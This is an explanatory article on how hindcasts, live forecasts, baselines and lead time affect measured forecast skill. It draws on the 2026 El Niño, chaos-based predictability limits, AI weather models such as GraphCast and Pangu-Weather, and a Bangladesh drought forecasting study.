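# Hindcasting and forecasting: how lead time and test design change the measured skill of time-dependent models

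## What hindcasts and forecasts are, and how they are scored

A forecast is a statement, made at one time, about what will be the case at a later time. Meteorologists, economists and engineers produce forecasts with models that run forward in time, but they cannot score a forecast until the outcome is known. They commonly test a model by running it over a past period, supplying only the information available at the start, and comparing the output with what happened. Climate scientists and oceanographers call such a run a hindcast, while people in finance and machine learning call it a backtest. The same model often scores differently on hindcasts than on forecasts issued in advance, and much of the difference comes from the lead time, which is how far ahead the model predicts, and the design of the test.

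In 2026, for example, an El Niño developed in the tropical Pacific. An El Niño is a spell of unusually warm surface water in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. On 21 May, the *Global Seasonal Climate Update for June-July-August 2026* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, forecast a June–August sea-surface temperature about 1.8°C above normal, averaged over several forecasting systems. That forecast was for Niño 3.4, a box of ocean between 120°W and 170°W that forecasters use as the standard gauge of El Niño. At the end of April, the temperature there was only about 0.5°C above normal. In September, the *September 2026 Quick Look* (2026) from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University reported that the June–August average was 2.03°C above normal.

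The *forecast origin* is the time when a forecast is made, and a genuine forecast uses only information available by then. The *valid time* is the period being predicted, in this case June to August 2026. The *lead time* is the time between the origin and the moment being predicted. For a forecast made on 21 May, it runs from about ten days for the start of June to a little over three months for the end of August. The *horizon* is the longest lead time that the forecast covers. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), published on 3 December, covers four overlapping seasons from one origin. It gives the chance of El Niño as near 100% for December–February and January–March, 90% for February–April, and 80% for March–May 2027, the last season within its horizon. The declining percentages are the forecasters' own estimate of their uncertainty, but measured skill also falls with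 lead time.

The origin is easy to get wrong. Strictly, it is the time of the last observation that entered the models, which must be earlier than the publication date. An error of a few weeks can matter a good deal. Terra Daily's *Odds rising for very strong El Nino* reports that Carlo Buontempo, director of the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service, told AFP that all the models in the service's El Niño forecast had shifted upward between 1 May and 1 June. The ocean then warmed sharply, so labelling a June run as a May run would have overstated the model's skill.

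### Four kinds of test

Tests of a forecasting model differ in who had the outcomes, and when. The table lists four of them, with the least demanding first.

| Test | State of the model at the origin | What the evaluator has | Wait for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the training data | Its parameters come from the very outcomes under test | Everything | None |
| Hindcast | Its inputs stop at a past origin, but its builders have lived through what came next | The outcomes, before the run starts | Computing time only |
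| Post-release holdout | Final, and released before the outcomes existed | The outcomes, before choosing what to run and how to score it | Until enough has happened since release |
| Live forecast | Final, with the outcome still to come | No outcomes until the forecast is on record | Until the valid time has passed |

A good fit to the training data is very weak evidence that a model will predict well. A curve with as many free coefficients as there are data points will pass through every point and may be useless for predicting the next one. Checking the fit can still identify models that fail even on the training data.

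A hindcast restricts the inputs a model receives. For the Pacific, modellers would set the ocean to its observed state in, say, early May 1997, run the model forward to August, and repeat this for every other year with adequate records. The great advantage is the number of cases. Risbey, Squire and colleagues stress in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* (2022) that skill only has meaning over repeated trials, and that even seasonal forecasting has uncomfortably few of them. A live record gains only one June–August season per year, whereas thirty years of hindcasts can be produced as fast as the computer can run them.

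Hindcasts are also used to correct forecasts. A climate model drifts away from the real climate as it runs, by an amount that varies with lead time. Forecasters estimate the drift from many hindcasts at the same lead time and subtract it from the new forecast. This is sensible, but those hindcasts are then no longer a clean test of the corrected forecast, because they have partly served as training data.

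The value of a hindcast score also depends on whether the past resembles the period of interest. Risbey and colleagues think this assumption roughly holds for forecasts from a few weeks to a decade ahead, because the climate of recent decades is not too different from today's. They call it an open question whether it holds for estimates many decades ahead, when greenhouse gases will have changed the underlying climate. The other concern is that a model's builders know how 1997 turned out and may have kept the version that did well on it, which is one of several ways later information can get into a hindcast.

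A post-release holdout tests a model on data from after its release. If a laboratory publishes a model in January and somebody tests it in December on the months in between, the model cannot reflect data from those months, provided the file has not changed since January. However, the evaluator has seen the data and can still choose, even without bad intent, the series, settings and score that make the model look good or bad.

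A live forecast also removes this freedom if it goes on record in full, but scoring it takes time. The May forecast for the Pacific took four months to yield a single pair of numbers. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026), issued on 21 October, predicts about 3.8°C and will have no score before February 2027. Live records are also rather messy evidence, since agencies upgrade their models along the way and the record mixes versions.

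A forecast that is meant to be scored has to name its index, and preferably its dataset, beforehand. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for August-September-October 2026* (2026), published in July, forecast 2.9°C for that season. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a US weather service briefing of 30 November, gives 2.0°C for the same three months. Most of the 0.9°C difference arises because the two figures use different indices. The American figure is a *relative* index, which subtracts the warming of the tropics as a whole and rescales what remains. In September the relative index was 2.1°C for the month, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), while the traditional index reached 3.0°C in the middle of the month. The center also moved its relative index to a new temperature dataset in August, halfway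 through the event.

### What different fields call these tests

Usage varies enough to cause misunderstandings. Weather services say *reforecast* when they rerun the current version of a model from past dates. Seismologists speak of a *pseudo-prospective* test when they give an earthquake model the catalogue only up to some past date and score it on the later part. Both are hindcasts as the table uses the term.

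*Retrodiction* is a looser term that physicists and philosophers of science use when a theory accounts for a fact that was already known. For example, general relativity accounted for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Newtonian gravity could not fully explain. Such cases have no forecast origin or lead time.

*Hindcast* has two meanings. *Prediction Terminology*, in the documentation for the climate prediction scoring package climpred, defines hindcasts as retrospective forecasts that start from a reconstruction of past conditions. That reconstruction is often a reanalysis, which combines old observations with a physical model. Oceanographers who study waves often use the word for a test in which they feed the recorded winds of a past storm through a wave model for its whole duration and check the wave heights. Even excellent results don't show how well anyone could have forecast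 the waves, because a forecaster would also have had to predict the wind.

A climate *projection* simulates the response to greenhouse gases and other outside influences, without starting from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. Modellers can run one over the past, which Risbey and colleagues call running it in hindcast mode. They can then check its long-run statistics, but there is no point in checking whether it had an El Niño in the right year.

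The word "backtest" can mislead in bank regulation. The Basel rules require large banks to backtest their estimates of the daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Banks make these estimates each day and then compare them with what happened, so this backtest is closer to a live record than to a hindcast.

A *backcast* is a different operation from all of these. It starts from a present state and works backwards, for instance to estimate river flow in the years before anyone installed a gauge. A hindcast starts from a past state and runs forwards, in the same direction as a forecast. (Planners also use "backcasting" for reasoning back from a future that they would like to see, which has nothing to do with testing a model.)

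### Baselines and scores

The most common measure of error for a forecast of a single number is the mean squared error. With forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The figure means little alone, because an error of half a degree is poor in a calm tropical sea and remarkable for a day in a Canadian spring. Forecasters therefore compare it with the error of a *baseline*, a simple reference forecast that anyone could have made. The skill score is the fraction by which the forecast reduces the baseline's error:

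$$\mathrm{SS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}} .$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and one no better than the baseline scores 0. Below zero there is no floor.

The two most common baselines are *persistence*, which predicts no change from the latest value, and *climatology*, which predicts the long-run average for the place and season or, for probability forecasts, the full distribution of past outcomes. Climate modellers sometimes add a set of runs from the same model that don't start from recent observations. Comparing the forecasts with these runs isolates what the starting state contributes.

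For the May forecast of the Pacific, persistence gives 0.5°C and climatology gives zero, because the index measures departures from the average. The outcome was 2.03°C, so the forecast missed by 0.23°C, persistence by 1.53°C and climatology by 2.03°C. The skill score, calculated from the squared errors, is about 0.98 against persistence and 0.99 against climatology. The 0.23°C miss is approximate because WMO and IRI may measure anomalies from different baselines. WMO's seasonal maps use 1993–2009 as their reference period, whereas the Climate Prediction Center's anomalies use 1991–2020.

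These numbers are impressive, but they are not evidence of skill, because skill is a property of a system that issues many forecasts. Risbey and colleagues hold that calling a single forecast skilful is not strictly meaningful. If the ocean had stayed at 0.5°C through August, persistence would have had no error, and the same forecast would have had a skill score of minus infinity. Persistence does badly in a year of dramatic change and is very hard to beat in a quiet one, so a score from a single year depends on the year as much as on the model.

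Weather forecasters rely on a further measure, the *anomaly correlation*. Let $c_i$ be the climatological value for case $i$, where the cases can be points on a map or successive dates. Then

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - c_i)(o_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - c_i)^2 \; \sum_i (o_i - c_i)^2}} .$$

The anomaly correlation runs from −1 to 1, and in weather forecasting 0.6 is usually considered the lowest value that indicates useful skill. Subtracting climatology prevents a model from scoring well just by predicting that July is warmer than January. The anomaly correlation measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of departures from climatology, but not whether they are the right size. If the observed anomalies are 2, 4 and 6 degrees and the forecast anomalies are 1, 2 and 3, the anomaly correlation is a perfect 1, even though the forecast anomalies are half the observed size.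 The forecast's skill score against climatology, which does account for size, is 0.75.

Three other scores are common enough to need a definition:

- The *Brier score*, for yes-or-no events, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not; lower is better.
- The *continuous ranked probability score* extends this to a full probability distribution by adding up the squared differences over every possible threshold, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error.
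- The *mean absolute scaled error* divides the model's average absolute error by that of a one-step persistence forecast (or a seasonal version of it) over the training data.

Two forecasts of the same event illustrate the Brier score. On 8 October 2026 the Climate Prediction Center gave an 83% chance that October–December would bring a historic El Niño, meaning a relative index of at least 2.5°C over three months. By 12 November, in the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), its forecasters had cut the chance to about 60%. If the event happens, the October forecast scores 0.03 and the November one 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.69 and 0.36. The later forecast had more information but will still score worse if the event happens, which is another reason to average scores over many events before judging a forecaster.

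### Predictability and skill

A low score can mean that the model is bad or that the system is hard to predict. *Predictability* is how well a system could be predicted, and *skill* is how well a given model predicts it now. To measure skill, climpred correlates the predictions with observations. One way to estimate potential predictability is a "perfect-model" experiment. Researchers pick random starting dates from a long simulation, launch a group of almost identical copies from each date, then treat one copy as reality and the others as predictions of it. Because all the copies follow the same equations, the only error comes from the growth of tiny differences at the start. With hindcasts, the equivalent is to compare the runs with the reconstruction that supplied their starting states.

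A better model or better starting data ought to help when skill is well below potential predictability, but there may be little left to gain when the two are close. But the estimate of potential predictability also comes from a model. If the simulated ocean is more erratic than the real one, the estimate will be too low, and a mediocre forecast may seem close to the best possible.

Predictability also varies by place and season. In some regions, erratic local conditions drive spring weather, while winter cold snaps follow polar winds that forecasters can track as they approach. The same method will therefore score higher there in January than in April.

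## Why skill falls as lead time grows

Skill falls with lead time even for a perfect model, because a system's present state is less useful for predicting states further in the future. How quickly it falls depends on the system. The easiest case to work out exactly is a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock.

### Decay in a simple series

Let $x_t$ be the departure from climatology at step $t$, in units that give it a variance of one. In a *first-order autoregressive* series,

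$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad 0 < a < 1 ,$$

where the shocks $\varepsilon$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $1-a^2$ (the value that keeps the variance of $x$ at one). Applying the rule $h$ times gives

$$x_{t+h} = a^h x_t + \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} a^k \varepsilon_{t+h-k} .$$

Every shock in the sum comes after the forecast origin, so the best available forecast is $a^h x_t$. The sum is the error, and its variance is

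$$(1-a^2)\left(1 + a^2 + \dots + a^{2(h-1)}\right) = 1 - a^{2h} .$$

Climatology always predicts zero here, so its error variance is one. The best forecast therefore has a skill score of $a^{2h}$ against climatology and an anomaly correlation of $a^h$. The table gives the values for $a = 0.9$.

| Lead (steps) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill score of the best forecast | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
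| Anomaly correlation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Skill score if the forecaster uses 0.95 for $a$ | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The anomaly correlation drops below the usual threshold of 0.6 just before lead 5, when the skill score is about 0.36. The last row matters in practice because forecasters have to estimate $a$ from past data. An error of 0.05 in that estimate has almost no effect on skill at lead 1, but it halves the skill at lead 10 and makes the forecast worse than climatology by lead 20.

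The forecast that minimizes squared error also shrinks towards the average as the lead grows. At lead 20 it is only 12% of today's value, so it varies less than reality. Climate researchers call this forecast *damped persistence* and often use it as a null model. *Absence of internal multidecadal and interdecadal oscillations in climate model simulations* (2020) uses the word "predictability" only for skill beyond that of damped persistence. The skill of damped persistence relative to ordinary persistence rises from 0.05 at lead 1 to 0.44 at lead 20, because ordinary persistence deteriorates faster.

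If $a = 1$, the series is a *random walk*, in which every shock has a permanent effect. With shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance at lead $h$ is $h\sigma^2$, which grows without limit. The typical error doubles each time the lead quadruples. A random walk has no long-run average to return to, so climatology is useless as a baseline and persistence is the best forecast.

A regular seasonal cycle is as predictable five years ahead as five weeks ahead, so it can make a long-range forecast look far more skillful than it is. If a seasonal cycle of variance 4 is added to the autoregressive series above, the best forecast twenty steps ahead has a skill score of 0.80 against the all-year average and 0.015 against the average for the season. The score against the all-year average never falls below 0.8, however long the lead.

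### Chaotic error growth and the two-week limit

In the autoregressive series the uncertainty comes from outside shocks. The atmosphere would lose predictability without any, because it is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states develop into quite different ones. A small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially. If it doubles every $T$ days, an initial error $E_0$ reaches the largest tolerable error $E^*$ after

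$$t^* = T \log_2 \frac{E^*}{E_0}$$

days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth therefore adds about $3.3\,T$ days of useful forecast. Growth slows as the error approaches *saturation*, the point at which the forecast resembles the outcome no more than two random days from the same season resemble each other. If the forecast still varies as much as real weather, its mean squared error is then twice the climatological variance, and its skill score against climatology is −1.

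With a constant doubling time there is no ultimate limit, since each tenfold improvement in the starting data buys the same number of extra days. A finite limit needs smaller errors to grow faster. Suppose an error takes $T_1$ days to spread from features of one size to features twice as large, and a fraction $r$ of that time for each step down in size. Even an infinitely small initial error then reaches the largest scale after

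$$T_1\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_1}{1-r}$$

days. In turbulence theory, $r$ depends on how kinetic energy is spread across scales. Where energy falls off with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-5/3}$, $r$ is about 0.63 and the sum comes to $2.7\,T_1$. Where it falls off as $k^{-3}$, $r$ is about 1 and there is no limit. The real atmosphere follows the steeper law at large scales and the shallower one below about 400 km, so the case for a finite limit rests on the small scales.

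Edward Lorenz made this argument in 1969 with a simplified turbulence model. His model left out dissipation and the processes by which temperature contrasts feed storms, a weakness he later acknowledged. The two-week figure is slightly older. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global circulation model doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

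Later experiments with fuller models changed the figure only slightly. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the error in starting data to a tenth of today's level would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran near-identical copies of models fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. The differences between the copies stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

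The way small differences grow in the atmosphere is fairly well understood. Selz and Craig (2026) describe three stages in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny differences between two near-identical runs first grow very quickly in areas of convection, where rising moist air forms clouds and rain, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two runs no longer match. Gravity waves and outflow at the cloud tops then spread the differences. In the last stage, the differences grow at the scale of weather systems, doubling about once a day, until they reach planetary scale.

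Errors in the starting data of current forecasts are already large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems, so they skip the early stages of error growth. The butterfly effect takes over only once those errors are down to about a tenth of their present size. Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a conventional German model that solves the equations of motion, by shrinking the initial uncertainty in steps from 100% to 0.1% of its present level. Lead time rose steadily with each reduction at first, but below 10% the gains dwindled, and forecasts reached a limit of 12 to 13 days. This limit depends on the threshold for a useless forecast, which they set at a quarter of the saturated spread.

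### AI weather models and the missing butterfly effect

AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of reanalysis data, usually ERA5, to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, forecasters feed each output back in as the next input. These models match or beat conventional ones on many measures, but tiny errors don't grow in them as they do in ICON, a conventional model.

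Selz and Craig ran six AI weather models from 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, with initial differences a thousandth of the normal size. In the highest-resolution run of ICON, a physics-based model, the spread in the winds grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. Two of the AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed only the slow growth typical of large errors. If that were realistic, better starting data could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed faster early growth, but it was numerical noise spread evenly over the globe rather than concentrated where it was raining. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

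These results come from a single starting date, although the runs were global and so covered many kinds of weather. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) used the same date for four models designed to produce a spread of possible outcomes. In all four, errors moved from small scales to large ones over time. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early error growth at small scales, but the evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM's ensemble version. The small-scale spread in the other three was already saturated at the first time step, so there was no early growth left to observe.

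Researchers disagree about why the butterfly effect is missing. Selz and Craig point to errors in the training data. The errors in the reanalysis are roughly a thousand times larger than the differences they tested, and a network trained to minimise average error will learn to predict the mean over that uncertainty. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead point to what the training data leave out. The data are snapshots taken hours apart, on a grid too coarse to resolve clouds, with some variables missing. A network trained on them learns the average effect of small, fast processes without simulating the processes themselves, so it avoids their rapid error growth. This would explain both the missing butterfly effect and the surprisingly good forecasts.

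Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, starting one forecast a month in 2020 and 2021. They measured how long the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard summary of large-scale weather about 5 km up. It stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, at a rate approaching that of the weather model ICON.

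A simpler possible explanation is that errors build up over many short steps. Before this experiment was published, Selz and Craig noted that Pangu-Weather's networks are less accurate at shorter time steps, and that its designers meant the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps. Reaching 9.3 days takes about nine applications of the 24-hour network but 223 of the 1-hour network, and each application adds a small error. A network trained on single steps might fail in this experiment whether or not it had learned anything about small-scale physics.

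Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a partial answer from a toy system, the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different portions of the simulated data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at a coarse time step, forecast them well, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true equations. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest step reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Networks trained on only the slow variables still lacked the rapid growth at the finest step, so taking more steps cannot be its cause in this system. This doesn't settle how much of Pangu-Weather's loss of accuracy comes from repetition alone, because only the step changed in Pangu-Weather's case.

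The researchers do not call the error growth they saw in Pangu-Weather the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network became unstable near the poles, so they left out latitudes beyond 60° when measuring error growth. It also generated small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and the fastest early error growth did not always coincide with rain.

The evidence on training data favours coarse-graining as at least part of the explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on climate model output, which contains no observational error, and the butterfly effect was still missing. In the toy system, networks trained to minimise squared error did reproduce it when they had complete data, so averaging over uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Model design seems to matter less, since Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) found in *The physics of AI weather models* that AI models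 with different architectures represent the atmosphere in similar ways.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards. These networks stayed above the 0.6 skill threshold for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast network. Running the real equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing then amplify the smallest errors. The networks can run backwards because they have learned a smoother atmosphere with little fine detail.

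This casts doubt on using the models to measure how predictable the atmosphere is. It doesn't make them worse at everyday forecasting, where the starting errors are so large that slow error growth dominates anyway.

### A hindcast with skill to 27 days

Vonich and Hakim used an AI model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. GraphCast is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the forecast error. They started a forecast from ERA5 data and compared it with ERA5 data for the following days. Then they adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated this many times. They began with a two-day window and lengthened it by three days at a time, which made the search more manageable.

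They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, with a 14-day window. The squared error at day 10 fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starts, they used more precise arithmetic and a 32-day window. With these settings, the anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal surface stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, and the forecasts remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

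Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because their starting states contain information from the 14 or 32 days they were supposed to predict. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so the network itself had not seen 2020, but the result is still closer to a fit to the training data than to an ordinary hindcast. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting states in real time, and no live forecast has matched the result.

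The experiment can show only that good starting states exist, but the researchers argue that none should if small-scale errors really cap predictability at two weeks. They checked the forecasts against the reanalysis of the real 2020 rather than a simulated twin, and their adjustments to the starting data were on average about the size of its ordinary errors. The adjustments also made physical sense, because together they strengthen the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, and separate studies had found that ERA5 makes part of this flow too weak.

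The main concern is that the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's faults rather than improve the starting data. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may arise because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times and has no input for vertical wind. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments both improve the starting data and correct for GraphCast's faults. The average adjustment is the only part that a live forecaster could simply copy, and applying it to every start reduced the error by just 1–2% over 30 days.

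In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day, so a small change to the starting state grows about a billionfold by day 30. Vonich and Hakim used single-precision numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and had to stop at 14 days because longer windows needed ever finer adjustments. A forecast for day 30 presumably depends partly on differences in the starting state that are too small for any observing network to measure.

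Researchers disagree about whether the small-scale error growth missing from AI models is a defect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly in the real atmosphere too, in which case AI models lose little by ignoring them. Selz and Craig regard conventional models as more reliable on this question because their error growth is physically consistent, whereas AI models give differing results. The case for the conventional models is stronger for now, because an experiment inside a model that lacks the proposed cause of the predictability limit is weak evidence about whether the limit is real.

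### What slow components keep alive

The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Monthly averages can stay predictable for longer because parts of the climate system change slowly and keep influencing the atmosphere. According to *Sensitivity of winter North Atlantic-European climate to resolved atmosphere and ocean dynamics* (2019), seasonal skill depends mainly on how well a model simulates how slow components, such as ocean heat content and soil moisture, affect the atmosphere. This is why WMO could forecast Pacific temperatures months ahead in 2026, although no one could have forecast the wind there on a given day in August that far ahead.

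The autoregressive series shows how a small slow component can matter so much. Suppose daily weather is the sum of two independent series. The fast one has 90% of the variance and $a = 0.7$ per day, while the slow one has 10% of the variance and $a = 0.99$. A forecaster who can observe both has a skill score at lead $h$ of

$$0.9 \times 0.7^{2h} + 0.1 \times 0.99^{2h} .$$

In an example where daily weather is the sum of a fast-varying component and a slow-varying one, the skill score of a forecast for a single day is 0.54 at one day ahead and 0.08 at ten days, when the fast component contributes almost nothing. At 45 days it is 0.04, too low to help anyone plan for a particular day. But a forecast of the average over the next 90 days has a skill score of 0.33. Averaging cancels most of the fast variation and little of the slow, so the slow component makes up more than half the variance of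 the 90-day mean. Seasonal forecasts therefore usually predict three-month averages.

The ocean can carry a signal for years. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* (2025) recounts early perfect-model experiments in which the Atlantic's large overturning circulation was predictable up to a decade ahead and sometimes longer. The same experiments showed little sign that the winds above were predictable that far ahead. The ocean's slow changes help predict weather over land only if the atmosphere responds to them strongly enough for the response to stand out from the atmosphere's own noise.

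### When a model underestimates predictability

The predictable signal in Europe's winter weather seems to be stronger in reality than in the models. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores, influences European winters more than any other single pattern. Scaife et al. (2014) showed that the UK Met Office's seasonal system could predict it months ahead, but the predictable signal in the forecasts was unusually weak.

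Seasonal forecasters run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Whatever the runs have in common is the signal, and their scatter is the noise. The model's own estimate of predictability, its *predictable component*, is

$$\mathrm{PC}_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{signal}}$ is the standard deviation of the signal from year to year and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of all the runs. If the model represented reality perfectly, this would equal the correlation between the average of a very large ensemble and what happened. In 2014 Eade and colleagues proposed using that correlation to estimate the predictable component of the real world, and they found that models sometimes fall short of it. Their estimate is probably on the low side, because errors in the model reduce the correlation.

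Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, repeated the calculation with 132 runs for each of 23 winters from 1993–94 to 2015–16. The ensemble average had a correlation of 0.44 with the observed index, which they estimate would rise to 0.46 with unlimited runs. The model's predictable component was 0.31, so the average forecast predicted the real winters better than it predicted the model's own runs, a result known as the *signal-to-noise paradox*. Squaring 0.31 and 0.46, as in the autoregressive case, gives the share of variance that can be predicted, which is about 10% when estimated from the model's own runs and about 21% when estimated from its correlation with observations.

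Comer and colleagues think the signal is too weak rather than the noise too strong. Raising the signal from 2.5 to 3.9 hectopascals would close the gap and keep total variability within the observed range, while cutting the noise enough to do so would make the simulated winters unrealistically alike. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) reports that seasonal hindcasts from GenCast, an AI model, also underestimate the size of the oscillation's swings.

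The paradox is less certain than it looks from the headline numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the real-world figure runs from 0.06 to 0.77 because the record covers only 23 winters. When Comer and colleagues resampled the winters, the gap reversed in 21% of the samples. The gap was statistically significant only for years with an El Niño or its cool counterpart, La Niña, when skill is higher. Shi, Schaller and colleagues had warned in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* (2015) that short hindcasts can make forecasts look too noisy by chance, and that twenty years are too few to judge seasonal skill. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, extended the hindcasts back to 1900. The real and modelled predictable components of the oscillation were almost equal over the 110 years to 2009, but for 1981–2009 alone the real component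 was larger over Greenland and parts of the eastern North Atlantic.

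## How the baseline, the score and the training horizon change the ranking of models

Skill can rise with lead time even as the forecast gets steadily worse, because the baseline's error changes too. This happens in the autoregressive series from the previous section, again with $a = 0.9$.

### A baseline for each lead

In that series, persistence has a mean squared error of $2(1-a^h)$ at lead $h$, and the best possible forecast has $1-a^{2h}$. The skill of the best forecast against persistence is therefore

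$$1-\frac{1-a^{2h}}{2(1-a^h)} = \frac{1-a^h}{2} .$$

| Lead (steps) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the best forecast | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of persistence | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| Skill of the best forecast against persistence | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Skill of the best forecast against climatology | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.015 |

The last two rows describe the same forecast. Climatology's squared error is 1 at every lead, so persistence becomes the worse of the two baselines from lead 7, when $a^h$ drops below one half. At lead 20, always predicting the long-run average would score 0.43 against persistence, so almost all of the forecast's 0.44 comes from the weakness of that baseline. Measured against whichever baseline is stronger at each lead, skill climbs to 0.23 at lead 6 and then declines. A skill score is therefore hard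 to interpret without both its lead time and its baseline.

The mean absolute scaled error can mislead in a related way, because it divides by the one-step persistence error at every lead. If the shocks are normally distributed, the best forecast at lead 20 has a scaled error of about 2.2. This is better than a twenty-step persistence forecast, which would score about 3.0, even though a value above 1 seems to mean "worse than persistence".

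Drought forecasts for Bangladesh show the same effect in real data. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, predicted a drought index one to three months ahead for the country's eight divisions. The index measures rainfall minus the water the air could evaporate, summed over 3, 6 or 12 months and compared with what is normal for the time of year. Values of −1 or lower count as drought. Ahnaf and Sarkar trained the models on target months up to 2018, tested them on 2019–2024, and repeated each training run with five random seeds. The table gives the average results for the three-month index from XGBoost, a common decision-tree method.

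| Three-month index | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, skill against persistence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost, skill against the test-period average | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Persistence, skill against the test-period average | 0.32 | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| Drought months XGBoost caught, of 119 | 33.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Drought months persistence caught, of 119 | 66 | 38 | 22 |

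The highest skill in the study, 0.44 at three months, came from a model that detected no droughts. A constant forecast equal to the test-period average would have scored about 0.50 against persistence. That comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows the average of a future period in advance, but it shows how weak persistence had become as a baseline. Persistence was also of little use for drought warnings, with 22 hits and 112 false alarms.

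The baseline's skill falls sharply at a lead of three months because consecutive values of a three-month index share two months of weather, while values three months apart share none. Rainfall is correlated at 0.54 with the index two months later and at only 0.06 with the index three months later, so a model had very little information to predict from at that lead.

For the twelve-month index, by contrast, high explained variance can make a model look more skilful than it is. The best model explained 87% of the variance one month ahead, but persistence explained 85%. With a baseline this strong, a change of 0.01 in explained variance changes skill by about 0.07. Three months ahead, the skill of one neural network ranged from −0.70 to 0.17 over its five training runs, so a single run could have put it almost anywhere in a ranking.

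The selected network did well on every measure only for the six-month index. For that index, its skill against persistence stayed between 0.35 and 0.37 at all three leads, and it matched persistence at detecting droughts while raising fewer false alarms. But Ahnaf and Sarkar chose the network's input length by its score on the test years, which probably inflates its measured skill. XGBoost, which used a longer input, had similar skill two and three months ahead.

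### What an average over leads hides

For the three-month index, the best neural network led XGBoost one month ahead, by 0.41 to 0.37, and trailed it three months ahead, by 0.36 to 0.44. Both average 0.39 over the three lead times, so the average doesn't show that the better model depends on lead time.

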